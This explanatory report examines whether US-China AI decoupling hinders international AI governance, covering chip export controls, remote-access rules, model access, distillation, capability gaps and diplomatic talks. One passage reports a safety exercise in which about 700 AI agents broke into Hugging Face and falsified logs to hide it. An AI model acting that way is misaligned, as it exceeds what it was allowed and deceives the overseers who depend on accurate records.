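# Does separating US and Chinese AI development make AI harder to govern internationally, and would an open market do better?

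## The objection to separation, and what governing AI across borders requires

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and their AI industries have been moving apart for several years. In October 2022, the US government introduced broad export controls on advanced chips and the tools for making them. Export controls ban sales to foreign buyers or require a license for them. Companies have also cut ties. OpenAI, for example, closed its models to users in China. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, University of Hong Kong scholars Babic and Wong (2026) attribute that decision to the belief of OpenAI's chief executive that the United States should not cooperate with China.

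Separation, usually called decoupling, means that either government or companies cut trade, investment, research and other ties between the US and Chinese AI industries. In a guest post for the Internet Governance Project, two doctoral researchers at the University of Manchester divide it into three parts: the two countries work together less, depend on each other less, and develop technology along different paths. These changes can happen at different speeds. By the researchers' measure, China still relies heavily on US work in basic machine-learning techniques, while the US relies on Chinese work in robotics.

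Many people who worry about AI risk see separation as a mistake, because they think the US and Chinese governments will have to manage that risk together. Others see control over chips as the best safety tool available.

### The objection

Critics of separation point out that AI risks cross borders. Developers train a model in one country and users run it in another, so rules that bind only one of the two leading countries leave much of the danger in place. They also argue that separation leaves the two industries trading less, so both have less to lose if relations break down. Engineers from the two countries meet less often, officials know less about what the other side is building, and technical standards diverge. Each government then has less reason to accept common rules and less ability to tell whether the other follows them. In *Global AI governance essential in a divided world*, a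 column for the state-owned China Daily, Kettemann (2026) argues that rival blocs would keep all the risks of AI but lose the transparency and shared oversight needed to handle them.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, takes the argument furthest. It argues that US controls have blocked an international safety regime and will continue to do so, because no guardrails can work worldwide without China's government and companies. It also warns that if either the US or the Chinese government believed the other was close to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), it might attack the data centres involved. The Chinese government might also move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips come from.

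The claim has not held up in that absolute form, because the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents while the controls were still in force. The weaker claim that separation keeps such agreements few and limited may still be true.

It is also unclear how much of the deadlock comes from separation. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, lists obstacles that would mostly outlast a return to free trade. The US government can regulate its AI companies at home, so it gains little from binding them by treaty. The Chinese government will not accept verification (checks that each party is complying) that involves outsiders inspecting the inner workings of its models. International bodies cannot enforce much, and companies hold most of the information that regulators would need. Those who raise the objection therefore have to show how much separation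 adds to a problem that was already severe.

### Control as a form of governance

The opposing view starts from compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, takes many advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Whoever controls the sale of those chips can therefore influence who builds such models, an approach supporters call "compute governance". Chip rules of this kind work across borders without a treaty or the consent of the country they restrain. According to the Cairo Review, which opposes the idea, Anthropic has come to see compute governance as a practical way to enforce safety rules and prevent misuse.

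The same legal tools can also restrict models at home. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto licensing regime in which US officials use export controls to decide which American models the public can use, which only approved users can use, and which no one can use. This is governance by most definitions, but one government runs it alone.

By one argument, more trade could even make AI harder to govern, because rules are easier to write when commercial ties are thin. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* attributes the failure of a decade of tariffs and export controls to discipline American firms in China to business links that had grown too extensive for policy to control. Frontier AI still comes from about two dozen labs across both countries, most of them with ties to the state. The essay concludes that the two governments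 should agree on safety rules now, before commercial networks spread and become entrenched.

Both sides of this argument have a point, because a measure that limits what a rival can do may also make the rival less willing to cooperate. According to a September 2026 column in the Jewish World Review, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees contradictions in both governments' positions. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that the US government wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's AI progress as a threat, and that the Chinese government asks for substance without publishing an agenda of its own. Her advice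 includes avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

If the controls do slow dangerous development, dropping them to make the talks friendlier would give up a working safeguard for only the possibility of another.

### Four tasks

"International governance" covers several different jobs, and separation could hurt one and leave another alone.

The most modest task is for governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents through a direct line, or incident channel. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gives an example of when it might be used. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Had they broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether the US government was behind it. The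 consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring its AI companies to report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on the two militaries' talks about encounters at sea. These arrangements don't require much trade, but officials do need to know whom to call and have some reason to believe the answer.

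Sharing tests and safety methods requires more trust. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the two sides would discuss how to evaluate advanced models before release, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported. But a technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable. As a rule of thumb, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt a method that would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The figures are only illustrative, since there is no common scale for safety and capability. Where direct technical exchange looks too risky, Carnegie suggests discussing general approaches to testing instead.

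The two governments also share an interest in keeping dangerous AI capabilities from third parties. Both worry about terrorists and criminal gangs, as the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* noted in May 2026. Xiao considers this the most promising place to begin, and suggests measures such as voluntary "negative lists" of cyber operations that neither side would accept. Open-weight models are the hard case, because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, and developers cannot recall them once they are released. Chinese labs release many of their best models this way. A government acting alone can keep a chip from a terrorist group, but not a model that a lab in the other country has put online.

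Mutual limits on development are the most ambitious task. The nearest thing to a precedent is the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in late 2024 that only a human could launch a nuclear strike (Werbach, 2025, *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*). That promise restricts one use of AI and required neither military to give up much that it wanted. A limit on training more powerful models would require both governments to give up something they value, and each would want proof that the other had done so. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Some supporters of dialogue would not even seek such limits. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to remain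 a modest exchange of technical practice and to exclude export controls.

### From separation to an open market

Trade policy on AI ranges from full separation to an open market, in which companies sell chips, cloud services and models across the border with few or no government restrictions. Between the two is managed trade, in which governments allow sales within set limits on quality, quantity or use.

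Separation has its clearest supporters in the US Congress, where one lawmaker responded to the Chinese company DeepSeek's success in 2025 by introducing the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. According to the Internet Governance Project post, supporters give three main reasons: AI will decide military strength, the leading country will dominate the world economy, and that country will set global technical standards. The post casts doubt on all three. On growth, it points out that a country gains by using AI well, which it can do without having invented it. The military reason bears most directly on governance because it makes any Chinese gain look like an American loss.

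The Trump administration has moved towards managed trade. In December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to Chinese buyers, with a 25 percent fee on every sale. Senator Elizabeth Warren was among those who accused him of selling out national security. Werbach explains that the administration wants as much of the world's AI as possible to run on American chips and models, partly because that would preserve US leverage. The Biden administration had put more weight on delaying China's progress in AI.

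Supporters of a more open market have different reasons. Chip companies have money at stake, and the Cairo Review says the controls cost the semiconductor industry hundreds of billions of dollars. China Daily's *AI and data governance not zero-sum game* (2026) argues that barriers no longer work because Silicon Valley developers already build on Chinese models. Babic and Wong stress cheaper electronics for American households and the influence that comes from supplying everyone. Kettemann also criticizes decoupling, but accepts national control over critical infrastructure, sensitive data and security uses, and asks for openness in safety research and standards.

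### Why rivals who want the same thing may not get it

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained that states can end up in conflict without wanting it, because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a fleet in reply, the British saw it as aimed at them. US chip controls and China's drive for self-sufficiency fit this pattern fairly well, because each government can describe its own policy as defensive and see the other's as a bid for dominance. Jervis also warned against applying the idea too freely, because it describes states that would be content with the status quo. British leaders who thought Hitler would be content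 with it helped bring on disaster.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye held that dense connections between countries tend to make dependence mutual and coercion less useful. Nye later argued that states whose systems are entangled hesitate to attack each other because they would also damage themselves. Farrell and Newman (2019) reply in *Weaponised interdependence* that global networks are lopsided because money, data and goods pass through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what flows through it (the "panopticon" effect) or cut an opponent off (the "chokepoint" effect). Advanced chips look like a chokepoint. But a state that uses one pushes its target to build a way around it, and Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times in July 2026 expected further curbs to have this effect. The panopticon effect also matters, because a seller can learn things about a buyer that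 it would not learn about a stranger.

### Three tests for a policy

Jervis's account also supplies a way to judge policies. Suppose two governments have agreed to limit some kind of AI development. Each can keep the agreement or cheat, which gives four outcomes from one government's point of view: both keep it (CC), both cheat (DD), it keeps the agreement while the rival cheats (CD), or it cheats while the rival keeps it (DC). Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival's keeping its word. Comparing expected values, keeping the agreement is the better choice when

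*p* × (CC − DC) > (1 − *p*) × (DD − CD)

The left side is the benefit of honesty towards an honest partner. The right side is the loss from being the only honest one.

Babic and Wong believe AI resembles the Stag Hunt because one country's use of a model does not stop another from using it. In that game, hunters do best by catching a stag together, but each can settle for a rabbit alone. Cooperating with a trusting partner (CC) gives a better result than cheating on them (DC), so enough trust will produce cooperation. Their reasoning is persuasive for medicine or commerce but much less so for military power, where each country wants to be ahead of the other. If cheating on a trusting partner gives the best result, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The left side is then negative, and no amount of trust is enough in a single round. Cooperation then requires repeated dealings, in which a country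 that cheats loses the benefits of later rounds.

The first test of a policy is therefore whether it makes agreement more attractive, by raising the rewards of a deal, reducing the gains from cheating or making the lack of a deal worse. Export controls can do the last of these if the US government offers to lift them in exchange for something. Jervis was cautious about such pressure because the other side can refuse unless deadlock becomes its worst outcome, and over time it may decide that it faces an aggressor.

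The second test is whether a policy makes an agreement easier to check. When each side is willing to comply if the other does, both inspection and splitting one large bargain into small steps raise *p*. Each step shows whether the other side has kept its word.

The third is whether a policy makes an agreement slower to break. This depends on the response window, the time a country has to act after its rival secretly breaks the agreement and before the breach becomes decisive. A country with a long window can risk trusting its rival because it would still have time to respond if that trust proved wrong. But the window may differ between the two countries. A large American lead gives the US government time to react to Chinese cheating, but leaves the Chinese government more exposed to American cheating.

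## How far the two AI industries have separated

The US and Chinese AI industries have separated much further in some areas than in others. American companies are barred from selling their best chips to Chinese buyers. But American startups build products on Chinese models, and people from China make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States.

### Chips and the machines that make them

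The US government restricted hardware first. In late August 2022 it notified the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD of limits on their exports. On October 7 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, issued the broad controls on chips and chipmaking tools, which also covered components for supercomputers in China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). BIS also expanded its "foreign direct product" rules, which let it require a license for goods made abroad with American technology. Without those rules, a Chinese company could have ordered similar chips from a factory in Taiwan.

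BIS tightened the controls twice in the next two years. In October 2023 it stopped judging chips by how fast they exchange data and began using performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. It also restricted more chipmaking tools and extended license requirements to 43 countries to catch middlemen, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and more tools and software, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The same day, it added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign buyers who need a license for American goods.

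Since then the US has both tightened and loosened its controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a license to send advanced chips, or the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, to any country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) explains that in November 2025, after trade talks with China, BIS suspended for one year another rule, which had extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies.

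The United States loosened the controls further in December 2025, when it decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's newest chips. In January 2026 BIS began to judge applications to sell the H200 case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: sales to China could not exceed half of what went to American customers, an independent tester in the United States had to check the chips, and Chinese buyers had to adopt screening procedures. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits.

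Critics expected H200 chips to reach China in large numbers. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Far fewer arrived, largely because the Chinese government required its own import licenses. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came only in August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and about 600,000 were reportedly being held in Hong Kong until they were permitted to enter the mainland.

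Chinese officials want companies to buy domestic chips instead. Regulators have told new data-centre projects that receive any state money to use only domestic chips, according to two Reuters sources cited in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026). Then, on November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, although the US government still allowed the sales. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the previous quarter, and she gave no reason for the halt, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

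China still buys large quantities of foreign chipmaking tools. The Dutch company ASML does not ship China its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, but it sells some older types there and expects China to provide about a fifth of its 2026 sales. Making advanced chips without the best machines is expensive because fewer of the chips are usable. Heffernan cites an estimate that only 26 percent of the chips from the 7-nanometre process at SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, are usable, against 90 percent at TSMC in Taiwan.

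Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had also moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would have made up most of China's AI compute. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reported that researchers have found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models which suggest that developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These patterns indicate the type of chip, but not whether the developer smuggled it or rented it abroad.

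Chinese-made chips fill only part of the gap. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment and other evidence to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in June 2025. The site still has, by Epoch AI's estimate, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

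Horinger is limited by chips rather than electricity. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of power as Chinese ones, so a site running Chinese chips would deliver about 40 percent as much computing from the same power supply, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories make more of this memory. After that, the weakness of each individual chip would matter more. Huawei has also depended on a foreign supplier, using a stock of chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon) from TSMC to sustain production through 2024 and 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

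Still, Chinese developers now use Huawei chips for serious work. In December 2026 DeepSeek announced that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. The announcement is only about running a finished model for users. Training a new one is harder to move to weaker chips, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks.

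### Rented computing power

For several years, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one abroad. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not mention computing power delivered over the internet. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies had good reason to think renting was legal. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

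The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 that China could draw on computing power equivalent to 4.6 million H100 chips, one million of them in foreign data centres. It projected 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million abroad. About 65 percent of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. These figures are rough, and the institute was arguing for tighter limits on cloud access. The US government also lacks good records. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for requiring cloud providers to identify their customers, partly because officials cannot otherwise know how Chinese companies use the capacity.

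A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this route. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It requires a license for advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of peak computing speed that accounts for numerical precision.

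The BIS rule's limit is the power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or less than one percent of Horinger's. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked data centres. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the operator later switches them to Chinese customers, so a chip's legal status now depends on who is using it. To prevent smuggling, BIS added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments.

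Some access will continue, because BIS will consider applications case by case and exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), so it is too early to measure the effect on Chinese developers. The president of Tencent has said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

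The legal basis may also be open to challenge. BIS says its 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along, although it had supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access.

The US government has now also restricted the use of chips outside mainland China, where the Chinese government's own import limits had kept most of the licensed H200s. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

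### Models

American companies blocked Chinese access to their models before the US government did. OpenAI had already blocked users in China by September 2025, when Anthropic extended its own ban to overseas companies that may be under Chinese control, according to Liberty Times' *美中AI競爭升溫* (2026).

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to the US government and about 40 other organisations. At a meeting in Singapore that month, a representative of a Chinese think tank urged Anthropic's staff to let China use it, and they refused. The request was unofficial, but it alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council, La Nación reported in *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*. By August, Chinese officials feared that someone might use Mythos as a weapon against China, and they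 questioned why Anthropic would not let Chinese users have it for normal purposes, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*.

In June 2026 the US government went much further than restricting China when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models. The company believed that officials acted after learning of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Two weeks later the government let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and both models were available again on July 1.

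Allied countries lost access along with China. Thorbecke (2026), in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, argued that Chinese labs could now advertise reliability as well as low prices. No one can take away an open-weight model once a customer has downloaded it.

Chinese models enter the United States with few restrictions. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into the use of these models. Airbnb had put Alibaba models into its customer support, and DoorDash had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its main model on one from the Beijing company Moonshot. Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese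 AI* that Anysphere disclosed this only after the release.

Price is a large part of the attraction. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones per unit of text when a company buys access from the developer. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60 percent of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Their share of the whole American market could be higher or lower. As the House report warned, the OpenRouter figure leaves out companies that run Chinese models on their own machines. It also leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

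The chairs want the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Their proposals would leave most private use legal. Uren found the report vague about the security risks and thought the greater danger was that Chinese models may win commercially because they are good enough and far cheaper.

### Data and model outputs

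American officials have tried hardest to stop distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. An April 2026 White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models, according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. House investigators described fraudulent accounts that had generated millions of exchanges. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the director of the White House science office said in July that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation and had trained models on systems it was not authorised to obtain. In September the US government accused six Chinese firms of distillation. The Chinese government rejects such charges.

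Distillation is hard to prevent because the answers that customers pay for are also what a rival needs to train its own model. A company can close suspicious accounts and block Chinese addresses, but buyers can still get access through intermediaries in other countries.

The House report raised concerns about American data-labelling companies that openly supply training data to Chinese developers. This trade matters more than it used to because labs now rely heavily on post-training, in which they refine a model with specialised examples and exercises after it has learned from general text. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates that post-training will take 55 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5 percent in early 2024. China's own industry for this kind of data is at an early stage.

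Developers in both countries get their general text from much the same, mostly Western, internet. Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, and large Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers.

### Money and people

Both governments restrict investment. A US Treasury rule in force since January 2025 bars some American investments in Chinese AI and chip companies and requires investors to report others. The Chinese government has told AI startups not to accept American money without approval. It also blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, even though Manus had moved to Singapore.

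Losing American money could hurt Chinese companies, because far less private capital is available in China. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). Chinese state investment funds offset part of that difference.

The movement of researchers has changed less. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian, who cites this figure, adds that Chinese labs pay about an eighth of what American labs do and give researchers less computing power for experiments. A few prominent people have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist. But the researchers in the 2019 group had already settled in the United States, so the figure doesn't measure how many younger researchers now decide not to come.

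Both governments have also taken steps that could reduce these ties. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. An American order like the one in June 2026, which covered foreign nationals inside the country, could keep many Chinese researchers away from the most advanced models.

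### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap in capability run from about three months to a year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated in early December that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In May, some American officials thought the newest US models had widened the lead from about six months to between nine months and a year.

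The estimates differ partly because they cover different tasks. Raschka used the scores of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combine many benchmarks, while Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity. Developers can prepare a model for well-known benchmarks, so a broad score may overstate its abilities. A joint US-UK assessment also found an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, well below the latest American models in cyber abilities. For an agreement about dangerous capabilities, the cyber estimate is probably more useful than the general one.

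The choice of models also affects the measured gap. The officials counted Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public, while Raschka left out unreleased models. Both Raschka and Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, so a stronger closed model from a Chinese lab would not appear in either result. Timing can add to the difference, because a follower looks closest just after it releases a model and then falls back until its next release.

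Another common measure is Arena, where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. Heffernan reports this as a gap of 2.7 percent, which makes it look tiny, but percentages mean little on a scale whose zero point is arbitrary. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That is a modest advantage in ordinary conversation, and it is weak evidence of how well either model could break into a computer network.

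The gap in computing power is far larger than these results suggest. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, which would normally produce a lead of about 13 months. It puts the actual lead at 6.5 months and attributes the difference to distillation. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the lead, the institute's figures imply that each adds a little over three months, so a policy that halved China's training compute would set its developers back by about that much.

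The distillation part of the estimate is less certain. If Chinese labs have better training methods or more smuggled chips than the institute assumed, that would also make their models closer to the American ones than their known computing power predicts. In that case, stopping distillation would widen the American lead by less than the institute estimated.

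## Whether trade restrictions block diplomacy or give bargaining power

Trade restrictions have not stopped the US and Chinese governments from talking about AI. After four years of chip controls, officials met about it more often in 2026 than in any earlier year. They agreed to little that would require a major sacrifice from either country, and people who follow the talks disagree about why. Some think the controls keep the agreements small, while others think only the controls could get the Chinese government to accept larger ones.

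### Talks and restrictions since 2023

Fudan University in Shanghai traces official AI dialogue between the US and China to the summit that Presidents Biden and Xi held near San Francisco in November 2023. Two weeks earlier, both governments had attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. These two meetings and most of the later ones came within a few weeks of a new American trade measure.

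| Meeting | Nearest US trade measure | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 1–2, 2023 | Tighter chip controls, October 17 | 15 days |
| San Francisco, November 15, 2023 | The same controls take effect, November 17 | 2 days |
| Geneva, May 14, 2024 | Higher tariffs on Chinese chips, electric cars and other goods | Same day |
| Lima, November 16, 2024 | Controls on memory chips and chipmaking tools, December 2 | 16 days |
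| Beijing, mid-May 2026 | Closing of chip "loopholes", by June 4 | About 3 weeks |
| New York and Washington, late September 2026 | Earlier controls stay in force | – |
| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad, announced November 16 | 3 days |

China joined 27 other countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park in declaring that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration set no limits or common tests. Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco that their officials would discuss AI risks, and the officials met for one day in Geneva the following May. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round of talks.

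In Lima, Biden and Xi issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The US had already adopted that policy in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. They did not define human control, so an officer who has three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation might satisfy the wording. They also did not provide any way to check compliance.

At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the agreement but gave no agenda or date. The summit also advanced plans for new boards on trade and investment, but according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the economic arrangements left AI and export controls "outside the room".

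By September AI had entered the trade talks anyway. Bessent discussed it with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, during a round of tariff negotiations. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The official report on that day's talks, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gave AI one sentence. The same officials now negotiate over tariffs, minerals and AI risk, so they can trade concessions on one for concessions on another.

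The Washington summit a few days later produced the most concrete result so far. The two governments agreed to set up an incident channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

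It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end. Even a well-designed channel can fail for political reasons. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

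Bessent said on November 10 that the next round of dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later and, according to Bessent, agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

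This pledge covers far more than the nuclear statement of 2024, but it is much looser. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. The words "major" and "involved" have no agreed meaning. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the limits were clear. He added that China's military wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its opponents, so a strict version of the pledge would require it to give something up. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reported that Trump spoke of minimal safeguards but, when asked what these would be, said he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

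China's account of the Shenzhen meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. By early December, neither government appeared to have published a definition of an incident or results from a separate dialogue session in November. The leaders' next chance to make progress is the G20 summit in Florida on December 14 and 15, where they are expected to meet for the fourth time since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*.

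### What has made the Chinese government suspend talks

The clearest suspensions of diplomacy were over Taiwan. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, which the Chinese government claims as its territory. Beijing responded by cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending cooperation on climate change, drugs and crime. Two months later the US government introduced its first broad chip controls. Biden and Xi still met in Bali that November and agreed to reopen the climate talks, which suggests that the chip controls mattered less to Beijing than Taiwan did.

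Talks on nuclear arms control followed a similar pattern. American and Chinese officials began them in November 2023, about three weeks after the US government tightened its chip controls. China suspended them in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

Sanctions have occasionally obstructed diplomacy. In 2023 the Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu, refused to meet his American counterpart in Singapore while he remained under US sanctions for buying Russian weapons. Those sanctions named him personally, which may explain why he reacted to them differently than to chip restrictions. Still, the case is a reason not to assume trade measures are harmless to security talks.

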